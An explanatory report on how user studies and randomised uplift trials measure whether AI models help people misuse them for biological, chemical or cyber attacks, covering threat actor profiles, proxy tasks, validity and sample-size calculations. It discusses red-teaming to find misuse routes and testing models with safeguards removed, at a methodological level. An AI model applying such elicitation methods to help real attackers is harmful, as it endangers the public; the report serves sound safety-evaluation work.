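# How studies of people using AI models help map misuse threats

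## What model-user evaluations are and what they measure

A model-user evaluation is a study of how people use an AI model and what results, rather than a test of the model alone. Researchers run these studies on medical advice, programming, teaching and legal work. Some also run them on misuse, which means using a model to cause harm or prepare to cause it. Companies and governments use the results to help decide which threats to take seriously.

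The easiest way to gather evidence on whether a chatbot could help an untrained person complete a harmful biology project is to score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Those scores look alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on one virology troubleshooting test outscored 94% of expert virologists. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who had leading chatbots as well as the internet, 4 (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone. The chatbot users tended to get further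 through the intermediate steps, so the models may have helped somewhat, but the benchmark scores could not have predicted these results.

An exam tests a model without a user, so it misses what is lost when a person works with the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in a setting unrelated to misuse, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to judge medical scenarios, using either one of three models (all old by now) or whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group did better than they did. Part of the loss occurred because users left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening message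 of 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and users often failed to pick the right suggestion from the several they were given. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. The user study in *ChatBench* (2025) found something similar for general-knowledge questions, where a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it.

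Laboratory work also involves manual tasks, which no written exam covers. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

A model's exam scores can reflect real usefulness to people. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat the available expert scores on three of four benchmarks. The samples were small (10 people on the written tasks, 47 on the coding ones), and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. So the gap between what a model can answer and what a person can do with it varies a great deal with the task, and evaluators have to observe people using the model to measure it.

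### The three forms

A model-user evaluation studies how people use a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that many "human evaluations" use people only as judges. Google, for example, asked specialists to assess a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This did not show what a person could have done with the answers. Model-user evaluations of misuse take three main forms.

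| Form | Who the people are | What researchers compare | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Recruits who stand in for the threat actor, the person or group assumed to be attempting the misuse | Results with the model and results without it | A causal effect |
| Red-teaming by people | Testers who deliberately try to find harmful uses or failures | Usually nothing, beyond checking the output against a rule | An example of possible misuse |
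| Analysis of recorded use | Actual users of a live service | Patterns across users or over time | A record of actual misuse |

A controlled trial can measure a model's causal effect because it assigns access to the model at random. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, explains that random assignment balances the groups on both known and unknown characteristics and lets researchers calculate how likely a difference is to have arisen by chance. A trial that compares what people achieve with and without a model is called an uplift trial. The choice of participants limits how realistic these trials can be. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts with experience of such studies, who said that nobody can recruit the malicious actors of most interest, so students and professionals take their place.

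Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could find through ordinary web search. The objection is fair when a red-team result is read as an estimate of uplift, but it has less force when red-teaming is used to search for routes to misuse. One success is enough to show that a route exists, while a trial tests a route chosen in advance and so is a poor way to discover a new one. Red-teaming can also show how hard a route was to find. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) suggest studying the tester's experience as a measure of the friction a person meets when trying to use a system for malicious ends. This friction matters because a route that took a specialist three weeks to find is a different threat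 from one that took an afternoon.

Recorded use is the only one of these sources that shows real misuse. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, rate chat logs above every other method for realism and scale, and note that large volumes of them let researchers study rare events that a controlled study might miss. They also list drawbacks: companies hold most of the data, the privacy problems are serious, and logs are weak evidence about causes. The log of a conversation about a harmful project usually ends with the model's reply, so it does not show whether the user acted on that reply or would have managed without it.

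### Operators and targets

In the biology trials, the participant uses the model and stands in for the person who would do the harm. In persuasion studies, the participant usually stands in for the victim. The model, or someone using it, addresses the participant, and researchers measure whether the participant's beliefs or behaviour change.

The baseline depends on whether a study measures the operator, who uses the model to produce messages, or the target, who receives them. For an operator, the natural baseline is what the same kind of person could achieve with existing tools. For a target, it is what the person would have believed after receiving no message, or one from a human persuader. A large effect on targets is evidence that the messages work, but not that an unskilled operator could produce them, reach an audience and avoid detection. A full account of a persuasion threat therefore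 needs evidence about both operators and targets.

Measuring targets is worthwhile because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, a rater can label a reply manipulative without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision. They also distinguish misuse from cases in which users are harmed by their own use, such as when someone relies on a sympathetic chatbot and delays seeking professional help. Those cases have no threat actor, but researchers study them with many of the same methods.

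### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much having the model changes what people achieve. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it. The difference is 18% − 12% = 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5.

The ratio and the difference both matter, because either one alone fits very different situations. A ratio of 1.5 also describes a rise from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which is one extra success per 10,000 attempts, and a rise from 60% to 90%, which is 3,000 extra. A difference of 6 points also describes a rise from 1% to 7%, which is a sevenfold increase. Analysts need the difference to estimate extra successes. If 1,000 similar people tried with the model, about 60 more would succeed than without it. The ratio is often the better guide for a group with a different unaided success rate. For skilled people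 who succeed 40% of the time unaided, a constant ratio would imply 60% with the model, and a constant difference would imply 46%.

In medicine, the reporting guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* also recommends giving absolute and relative effects together, because relative effects tend to be more stable across populations but can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, however, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials followed such advice.

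Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure of uplift, partly because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and they treat the resulting infinity as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag makes sense for a person who truly could not have done the task unaided. In a trial, though, 0 successes out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and one lucky participant in the other group would be enough to raise the flag. The difference in that case would be 1 percentage point, which shows more clearly how small the effect is.

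The 6-point difference in the main example could also be due to chance. With 100 people per group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +16 points, so the invented result would be weak evidence of any uplift.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A trial can help measure it only if the comparison group has access to those tools and information. Suppose the 12 unaided successes came from people with internet access, and that only 4 in 100 people would have succeeded with neither the model nor the internet. A researcher who compared model users with people who had neither would report a gain of 14 points, but 8 of those points would come from the internet. The remaining 6 points are not yet a risk, because an extra success on one laboratory step adds no harm if everyone who achieves it fails at the next. Total harm also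 depends on how many people try.

Existing tools keep improving. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that a control condition is always relative to some technology, and one warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If later trials gave the comparison group last year's model, success might rise from 18% to 24% in one trial and from 24% to 30% in the next. Each trial would show a modest gain of 6 points, although the success rate would have risen from 12% to 30% since the start.

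### Three kinds of validity

Whether to believe the 6 points depends on the study's validity. Paskov and colleagues use three kinds of validity, all long established in social science.

Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. If "success" in the invented trial meant writing a plan that experts approved, the 6 points measure uplift in planning. They measure uplift in the harmful project only if planning was the obstacle. This is one plausible reason why Zhang and colleagues found large uplift on computer tasks while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion of laboratory work, although the studies also differed in their participants and scoring. The choice of control group also affects construct validity, since a group without ordinary tools doesn't represent what people could do without the model.

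Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference. If the 200 people had chosen their own groups, the more capable ones might have picked the model, and the 6 points could reflect their ability. Randomisation removes that problem but leaves others, such as control group members secretly using a chatbot, which would tend to shrink a real effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 internet-only participants admitted occasionally using AI for study assistance, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

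External validity is whether the result applies beyond the study's own setting. Results from a hundred students with a few weeks and no motive to do harm may not predict what a determined group with money and a year to spare could do, or even what students could do a year later. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with AI tools might show little uplift but could succeed after six months of learning to use them.

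### Where the approach came from

People have run user studies of computer systems for decades. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued clearly for making them a standard part of AI safety testing, proposing that AI systems be evaluated at three layers. The capability layer covers what the system and its technical components can do. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. In their misinformation example, evaluators need to know whether a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether public trust suffers. Most model-user evaluations belong to the human interaction layer, which few evaluations covered at the time. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a company summary of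 the work, put 85.6% of the evaluations reviewed at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact.

In 2024, Ibrahim and co-authors proposed a framework for designing evaluations at the middle layer, which they called "human interaction evaluations". It had three stages: identify the risk, characterise the context of use, and choose what to measure and how. They published a revised version at a conference in October 2025, which focused on harms that build up over repeated use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, even though each reply might pass a safety test. The revised framework still includes misuse as one category of harmful use, but no longer as the main concern.

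Misuse trials have developed alongside this work, on a small scale. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts who discussed 16 uplift studies on subjects from biology to software engineering. Seven were meant at least partly to assess worst-case misuse, and three of the 16 were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

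## Defining the misuse pathway and the user before testing

Researchers studying misuse learn different things from a trial with biology students than from one with professional hackers. They therefore need to define in writing whose misuse they mean before they recruit anyone. Otherwise they can choose the most convenient interpretation after seeing the results. This written definition, called a threat model, specifies the threat actor, the actor's access to the AI model, the harm, and the misuse pathway, which is the sequence of steps from the actor's intention to the harm.

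### What to settle first

Planning should start with the decision that the study will inform, because it determines the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial meant to inform the release of a new model, Beam. The developers tested whether Beam would give a novice more help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). This comparison suits a release decision because people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were held back. A government that wants to know how much AI models in general have made such projects easier would instead need a comparison group with no model.

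Researchers can test the wrong thing even when they know which decision a study should inform. One expert interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the 16 interviews described earlier, complained that studies measure how well people use AI now, when safety decisions often depend on how well people would do after a few years of practice with a released model.

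Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made the remaining choices unusually explicit in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists then graded the plans. They defined the harm as at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear scenario, acquiring nuclear material and passing it on. Their actor had a little relevant education, which for biology meant at least one completed college-level course in the life sciences but no completed major or minor in the subject. Participants also received a one-page profile of an imagined attacker, who in three of the four scenarios was a lone extremist with $7,500.

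The pathway ran from choosing a weapon and a target, through obtaining materials and producing the weapon, to using it and evading defences. The researchers chose the weapon and the target themselves, so the study could not show whether the model helps with those choices. Some narrowing is unavoidable, but the expert who complained about studies of present-day use also warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

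Model access covers the version of the model the actor can use and the safeguards that still work. Testing a public chatbot with its refusals and filters in place shows what an ordinary user could get. Testing without them better approximates what a skilled user could get from an open-weight model by removing its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and found material uplift only for radiological plans. The developers then added safeguards on that subject, and in a retest the model no longer crossed the threshold. The original result therefore applies to the model without those safeguards.

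Developers also need to define the tools the actor would have without the model. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a traditional search engine. That is hard to define because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes in its standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, search engines increasingly have AI built in. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to choose an appropriate base case before they call an increase in risk "minimal" or "substantial". The choice matters because a model could increase risk substantially compared with a library but only minimally compared with last year's chatbot.

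Researchers who don't first define the misuse pathway and the user tend to study the threats that their existing tests cover. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts risks by what models can do, who might misuse them and under what conditions. But its biological tests leave out AI systems that carry out research on their own, because no standard benchmark existed for them. The paper lists such systems as a critical area for future work.

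### Six attributes of a threat actor

Words such as "novice" and "well-resourced" leave most of a study's design undecided. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every actor by six attributes. Each attribute has four or five tiers, for a total of 29, and an actor's profile consists of one tier or a range of tiers for each attribute.

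| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Achieves what the field thought impossible | A cybersecurity standard for describing attackers |
| Domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Theories of skill and of hands-on know-how |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more | Research on how terrorist groups organise |
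| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Limits of access, control and scale |
| Finance | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more | Costs of past attacks |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | Planning times in terrorism cases and lengths of network intrusions |

Zhang drew the attributes from earlier work on terrorism, weapons and cyberattacks, including a RAND Corporation report that graded attackers by staff, knowledge, equipment, money and time. Four of the six sets of tiers are based mainly on existing theories, and the other two, for finance and time horizon, on data. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the finance tiers below $50,000.

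The time tiers have a weaker basis. Zhang combined planning times from 272 American terrorism cases with records of how long intruders stayed in a computer network before anyone noticed them (a median of 14 days in 2025). The two sources measure different things, since an intruder may prepare for months before entering the network. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as rough guides. There is also little evidence about the most expensive operations.

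Keeping the attributes separate helps researchers describe actors who are strong in some respects and weak in others. One of Zhang's examples is a lone extremist who has graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months available, but less than $1,000. This person has little use for a chatbot that explains biology and might gain more from one that helps with planning. A trial with second-year undergraduates would reveal little about how either kind of help would affect this person. But the profile covers only what an actor can do, so researchers have to describe the motive separately, as Gupta and colleagues did with their imagined attackers.

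Zhang also read the safety policies that 12 developers had published by April 2026 and copied out every description of an actor who might misuse a model for such weapons or for cyberattacks. The descriptions varied widely. Magic, an AI company, specified an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft wrote of "low-skilled" and "low-to-medium skilled" cyber attackers but gave no criteria for telling them apart. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either area. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models that nobody can withdraw after release, had largely not disclosed any such descriptions.

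The taxonomy is still a student's proposal. Zhang checked it against published criteria for taxonomies but did not test whether two evaluators would put the same actor in the same tiers. It is already useful as a form to fill in, though, because blank rows make omissions easy to notice.

### One threat, two actors

A hypothetical attacker breaks into a mid-sized company's network, steals customer records and demands payment. The attacker could be a beginner working alone for a month or a funded team with a year to work. The top half of the table describes these two actors by Zhang's attributes, and the bottom half shows a study that would suit each.

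| | Lone beginner | Funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types questions into a chatbot | Retrains models and builds software around them |
| Domain knowledge | None | Can run an intrusion unaided |
| Organisation | One person | 15 people with defined roles |
| Infrastructure | A home computer | Its own servers and tools |
| Finance | $500 | $2 million |
| Time horizon | One month | One year |
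| **Participants** | Adults with no security training | Security professionals working in teams |
| **Time limit** | A month, including time to learn | Several weeks on each of a few stages |
| **Tools without the model** | Web search, tutorials, free software | Commercial tools, existing automation, paid specialists |
| **Model access** | A public chatbot with safeguards | An open-weight model without safeguards, with a large computing budget |
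| **Main outcome** | Share who complete the simulated attack | Time and cost of each completed attack |

The outcomes differ because the team would probably succeed anyway. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts unaided, a model can add at most 10 percentage points. But a model that halves the time for each attack would let the team attack twice as many companies, and counting only successes would not show this. For beginners, the average time to finish is not very informative if hardly any of them finish.

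Most researchers couldn't have a team of professionals work on an attack for a year, so they would have to divide it into stages and give each team what the earlier stages would have produced. Zhang suggests that evaluators can similarly give participants the results of subtasks the real actor would already have mastered, so that nobody fails at a step where the actor would need no help.

The user's budget also affects how much computing power evaluators should give the model. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they had more computing power. A few cheap attempts would therefore understate what a team with $2 million could get from the model.

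Uplift for beginners is poor evidence of uplift for professionals, and vice versa. A model that explains the basics well could help beginners a great deal and professionals hardly at all, while one that automates tedious work might do the opposite.

### Choosing a proxy task

Participants in both studies would attack a simulated company that holds invented records. This is a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. It has to present the same obstacles as the real task, which is difficult to check. An expert running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that one of the team's big worries was whether its lab environments resembled the real world closely enough for any uplift to matter.

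Vaccaro and colleagues propose a quantitative way to check proxies. Researchers would first rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry it requires, the materials it needs and how easily others would detect it. They would combine the ratings into a similarity score for any two tasks. Then they would measure uplift on both tasks in many proxy-target pairs and calculate how closely the two sets of results correlate, with a suggested minimum correlation of 0.25. Finally, they would estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid depends on its similarity to the target. Because running the dangerous tasks would be unethical, researchers would begin with targets that are similar to the proxy but safe.

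In their worked example, the proxy is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is to plan how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They give the pair a similarity score (S) of 0.78 and estimate the chance that the proxy is valid as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59S)) = 0.88.

But the same formula gives 0.68 when the similarity is zero, so it would favour an unrelated proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the values for illustration and say the details still need empirical testing. The minimum correlation is also lenient, because a correlation of 0.25 means that uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Elsewhere in the paper they suggest a stricter standard of 25%.

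The example also shows how a high similarity score can mislead. Both tasks draw on much the same biology, but someone who writes excellent protocols may find that no supplier will sell to them. The proxy leaves out the purchase, which may be the hardest step.

How much a gain at one step matters depends on the rest of the pathway. Suppose an actor has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan, then a 2% chance of making the weapon, then a 50% chance of using it successfully. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5%. A model that raises success at planning to 90% brings the overall chance to only 0.9%, although a study of planning would show a gain of 40 percentage points. If the model instead raised success at production from 2% to 20%, the overall chance would reach 5%, ten times the original figure, and a study of planning would miss the increase. Testing only a step other than the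 bottleneck can therefore cause a false alarm or false reassurance.

Biology evaluations are open to this objection. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that they arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the sceptics will probably require uplift studies with physical work. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but defends cheaper tests as a lower level in a hierarchy of evidence. That defence works best when a cheap test covers a step that every attacker has to complete. Gupta and colleagues' large trial measured only planning, and they say its most fundamental limitation is that nobody carried out the plans.

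### Novices or experts

The choice of participants is more contentious. Many biological trials recruit novices, and critics say that this misses the people who are likely to gain dangerous abilities first. Someone who already knows the field may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly says that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. On this view, better-trained users may have had uplift for years before it shows up in a trial of novices. Critics add that past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that used sarin in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

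Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one adult in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, regardless of education. We would expect 100 such people among 100 million untrained adults and 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. A trained attacker would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one for the two groups to cause the same expected number of attacks.

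The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because a ratio of 1,000 is quite possible when a novice's chance of success is close to zero. It also assumes that everyone acts alone, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit the expertise it lacks. Still, the argument shows why a small gain among novices could matter a lot once that chance is no longer negligible.

There is also a practical reason to run novice trials, since several companies' policies refer to novices. In Zhang's survey, OpenAI's policy covers novices with a basic relevant technical background, and the policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic's policy covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, but it also has a separate threshold for expert-backed teams developing novel weapons, so a novice trial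 would address only part of it.

These labels do not match exactly. A biology graduate fits Anthropic's description but would have been too qualified for the biological part of Gupta and colleagues' trial. Such a graduate is close to the group that, according to the review, may benefit most.

A trial with novices does not measure how much a model helps someone who is stuck at a single step, or how much it speeds up people who would have succeeded anyway. A trial with experts can measure both, but it cannot show whether a model enables people to carry out an attack they otherwise could not. Experts also vary so much that a small trial may be inconclusive. Researchers cannot recruit some actors for either kind of trial, such as moderately resourced state weapons programmes. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would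 help these programmes.

If a developer can run only one trial and wants early warning, people with some relevant training seem to be the better participants. But a trial meant to test whether a model has crossed a novice threshold has to use novices.

### Assumptions to state in advance

Whichever group they test, evaluators often want to conclude from a poor result that a model is safe to release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true for that conclusion to hold. The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm. Failure at the proxy task must mean failure at the dangerous one. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full abilities (elicitation).

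For the hypothetical study of beginners, an evaluator would have to defend three statements:

- The study covers every route that a beginner could find.
- Nobody could steal the records without the skills that the simulation tests.
- Participants got as much out of the model as a real beginner would.

The claim about skills is easy to attack, because a beginner could buy a stolen password and skip most of the simulated intrusion.

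This standard is stricter than the correlation that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. Even if uplift on a proxy closely tracks uplift on the target across many tasks, the proxy fails Barnett and Thiergart's test if one easier route exists. Correlation is enough for deciding which threats to examine more closely, but a developer who says that a model cannot help an attacker needs the stricter standard.

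Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be defensible for misuse, provided that evaluators understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They expect this to be difficult when the attacker has a state's resources. Evaluators may also need more access than the public gets to elicit the model's capabilities adequately, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart are far more doubtful that the assumptions hold for AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes that no human would consider.

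Using today's tests to predict the dangers of future models also requires assuming that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for developers to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. The demand for a halt is controversial, but the list of assumptions is useful without it. They say that evaluations are probably worth running even when the assumptions are shaky, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe. They also warn against publishing details that would alert malicious actors to new routes to misuse.

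Zhang's proposal for a public registry would face the same problem. An independent body would record each study's actor profile, without sensitive details, before the results were known. Other researchers could then see which kinds of actor nobody had tested, but the actors could see this too.

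## Designing a controlled trial of AI assistance

Once researchers have a threat model and a proxy task, they must decide whom to recruit, what to give each group and how to judge the results. Many of these choices make a trial either more realistic or easier to interpret, but few do both. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example because they described its design in detail.

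### Recruiting and assigning participants

Most researchers recruit the people they can reach. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that recruitment ran mainly through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach. An AI company can easily recruit its own staff, but the *STREAM (ChemBio)* guidance warns that they may be more technically skilled than many threat actors and may help each other. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so a "novice" had little laboratory experience but might still know some biology.

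Researchers can also save money by giving a few people many tasks. Zhang and colleagues had 10 people work through their written tasks over two months, while most of the 47 people on the coding tasks did one each. But one person's answers resemble each other. Suppose 10 people each answer 30 questions, and the correlation between any two answers from the same person is 0.2. The 300 answers are then about as informative as one answer each from 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44 people.

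Pay affects how hard participants try. Bonuses for reaching milestones help motivate them to try as hard as a determined attacker would, but also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

The next step is to assign people to groups at random. In a small trial, chance can still put most of the skilled AI users in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to measure AI skill and subject knowledge beforehand and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, to randomise separately within sets of similar participants. This takes extra testing, and a very small trial has too few similar people to fill many sets.

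Randomising individuals works best if one person's result does not affect another's. In a shared laboratory, participants can copy each other or contaminate equipment that others use. Researchers can randomise whole classes or teams instead, but they then need more people because results within a group resemble each other. They can also have everyone work one round with the model and one without. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which reduces the number needed, but whatever people learn in the first round carries over into the second.

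### What each group gets

Some participants have barely used a chatbot, so many researchers train them first. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models before randomisation. Training only the model group would have required less teaching, but that group might have learned some biology from the lessons, which would have looked like an effect of the model. Training makes participants more like capable users and less like attackers who have never tried the tool, and it doesn't guarantee that they will use the models well. Practitioners consulted for STREAM said that participants often used the models less than researchers expected, while others relied on them so heavily that they forgot to search the internet.

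For the comparison group, Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on both the study laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. These restrictions made the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since a real novice could ask a stranger for help. Some researchers try to limit the comparison group to the internet as it was in 2023, but blocking chatbots does not remove the large amount of AI-written text now online.

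The May 2026 guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group. This separates the effect of the model from the effect of a better-designed interface. If the trial will inform a decision about releasing a product, though, researchers may want to include the interface's effect, because it is part of what users would get.

Researchers then choose the model. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Participants could use one model to check another's work, which brings the trial closer to measuring the most help AI could give. But nobody can attribute the result to a single model, so this design suits a government better than a company deciding whether to release its own model.

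### Testing the model alone

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing people with and without the model gives the uplift. Comparing people who have the model with the model alone shows how much the people add to or subtract from the model's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate a "synergy ratio" by dividing the success rate of people with the model by the higher of the other two rates.

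| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10% | 10% |
| Model alone | 30% | 5% |
| People with the model | 24% | 24% |
| Uplift ratio | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 |
| Synergy ratio | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 |

Without the model-alone condition, the two trials would give the same result. In trial A, people made the model less effective. Their success could rise to 30% if they learned to leave the task to the model, so the measured uplift understates what a practised user could achieve. In trial B, neither the people nor the model could do much alone, and the result depends on people's own skills and knowledge.

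Testing the model alone adds little work because it needs no participants, but it doesn't suit every task. A chatbot cannot do physical lab work, so in a laboratory trial researchers could use this condition only for the written stages. The model's score also depends on how many attempts and which tools the researchers allow. Vaccaro and colleagues call all three conditions necessary, but comparing people with and without the model is enough if the only question is whether people do better with it.

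### Choosing the outcome and grading it

Researchers should choose one primary outcome before they start. If they measure ten outcomes and highlight the most striking, they will often report a chance result. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks and judged each task by a physical test, such as whether enough cultured cells had survived. Physical tests leave little room for opinion, but they require a laboratory. Written plans are much cheaper to collect, but graders may reward a fluent plan that would not work in practice.

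Researchers can rarely blind participants to their group, since participants know whether they are using a chatbot, but researchers can blind the graders. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order of the work and checking how closely graders agree, with a minimum of about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's style in written work. Asking them to guess each participant's group would show how often this happens.

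### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of people succeed without the model, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, using a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For two groups of equal size and success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people per group is approximately

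n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. With 5% and 15%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × [0.0475 + 0.1275] ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137.2.

Rounding up gives 138, and a common variant of the formula gives 141, so the trial needs roughly 140 people per group.

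Trials need more participants when success is rare, because even a large relative increase is then a small absolute difference. Tripling the success rate from 5% to 15% adds 10 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 138 people per group. Tripling it from 1% to 3% adds only 2 points, which takes about 765 people per group to detect, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,800. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 sessions of four hours each. On that schedule, two groups of 138 would need about 43,000 hours of participants' time, and two groups of 765 would need about 239,000.

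Most misuse studies have been far smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and two had 10 or fewer people per group. With eight people per group and a pass-or-fail outcome, at least five model users would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant, even if nobody in the comparison group did.

Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines keep a stricter threshold for false alarms, 0.5% instead of 5%, because early mistakes could set bad precedents in a young field. Either change raises the number of participants in the example to about 230 per group, and both together raise it to about 350. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions to release open-weight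 models, since a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction later but cannot recall a released model.

They also suggest planning the trial to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power takes about 77 people per group, and Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77. A trial of that size has only about a 55% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, so it is too small for a government that worries about threefold increases.

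### Measuring partial progress

Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recording how far each person got. Suppose 2% of people finish a project without the model and 4% finish with it. Detecting that difference takes about 1,140 people per group. If 40% reach the halfway point without the model and 60% reach it with the model, detecting that difference takes about 95 people per group.

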